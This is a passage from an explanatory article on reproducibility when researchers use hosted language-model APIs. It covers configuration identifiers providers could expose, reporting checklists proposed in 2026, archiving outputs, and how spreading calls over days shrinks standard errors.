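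Providers could resolve much of this without publishing their source code. Each reply could include separate, stable identifiers for the weights, the system message, the serving software, the number format and the type of machine, along with the batch size and the number of cached tokens. The identifiers wouldn't need to describe the configuration, as long as equal identifiers always meant equal configurations. OpenAI's system fingerprint combines too much in one value to show which changes involve the model.

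Codes alone would leave cause and effect uncertain, because a provider might use certain machines only when traffic is heavy. The provider could settle this by sending a random 1% of calls, at all hours, to a fixed reference configuration and labeling them. Customers could then compare those calls with ordinary calls from the same minute. If the difference between the two groups grew at busy times, the cause would be the ordinary configuration, not the questions people ask at those times. Customers would have to trust the labels, though repeated log-probability checks could expose some false ones.

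### Reporting standards proposed in 2026

Most research with hosted models will never include such an experiment, so several groups have proposed what ordinary studies should report. In *Randomness In Large Language Models* (July 2026), Coqueret, Llull and colleagues attribute variation between replies to identical requests to deliberate sampling, silent model updates, numerical rounding and expert routing. They examine how this variation affects sentiment scores for corporate filings and the regressions that use those scores. They propose a standard for articles and replication packages (the data and code published with an article), with guidance for the editors who check them. They conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through proprietary APIs and that researchers should treat model outputs as draws from a distribution.

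Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, count a replication as successful if its results fall within margins set in advance, for instance two standard deviations of the original mean performance. In their chapter, due to appear in a book in 2027, they ask researchers who use generative models to report the version, prompt, software, sampling settings and dates of the API calls, and to repeat each task several times. They also warn that the model behind a name containing "latest" changes without notice.

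This is more realistic than demanding identical text, but the margin depends heavily on how the original study collected its runs. The chapter gives three accuracy scores for Google's open model Gemma 4 on a classification task: 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. Their standard deviation is about 0.001, so the margin would be roughly 0.002 either side of the mean. Three runs give only a very rough estimate. Even if nothing had changed and the scores followed a normal distribution, a new run would fall outside the margin about 23% of the time. With 20 original runs, it would do so about 7% of the time.

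More runs from the same afternoon don't solve the problem. Their spread includes sampling noise and the effects of serving factors that change quickly, but none of the variation between days. A later replication could fail because of a serving state that the original researchers never sampled. The chapter's list includes the date of access but not the hour, the host, the fingerprint or the spacing of the runs, and without these a reader couldn't investigate the failure.

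*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) presents GUIDE-LLM, which LMU Munich describes as a list of 14 items. The core items include the model version, the date of access, the parameters, the seed and the number of runs. The checklist also includes the exact API name and version, because different ways of reaching a model may involve different routing. This is a sensible minimum for a study of text labels, but it would not be enough to distinguish a version change from a daily pattern.

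*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists the weights, token rules, system prompt and serving software as things the provider may change, and advises researchers to log the seed of every random operation.

Since nobody can rerun an old server state, the stored replies may be the only lasting evidence. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* points out that researchers can preserve the outputs they get through an API, much as they preserve other data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, likewise treats its archived measurements as the reference for its numbers because the hosted models change. It also lists the exact provider names, reasoning settings and query dates.

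Researchers can also reduce the problem at no extra cost by spreading their calls out over time. Suppose that states lasting about an hour account for 1% of the variance of single replies, and a study makes 200 calls. In one sitting, the variance of the average is 0.01 + 0.99/200, or about 0.0150 times the variance of a single reply. In ten sittings of 20 calls on different days, it is 0.01/10 + 0.99/200, or about 0.0060, which makes the standard error 37% smaller. A researcher who made all 200 calls in one sitting would also report a standard error 42% too small, because replies from one sitting can't show how much sittings differ.
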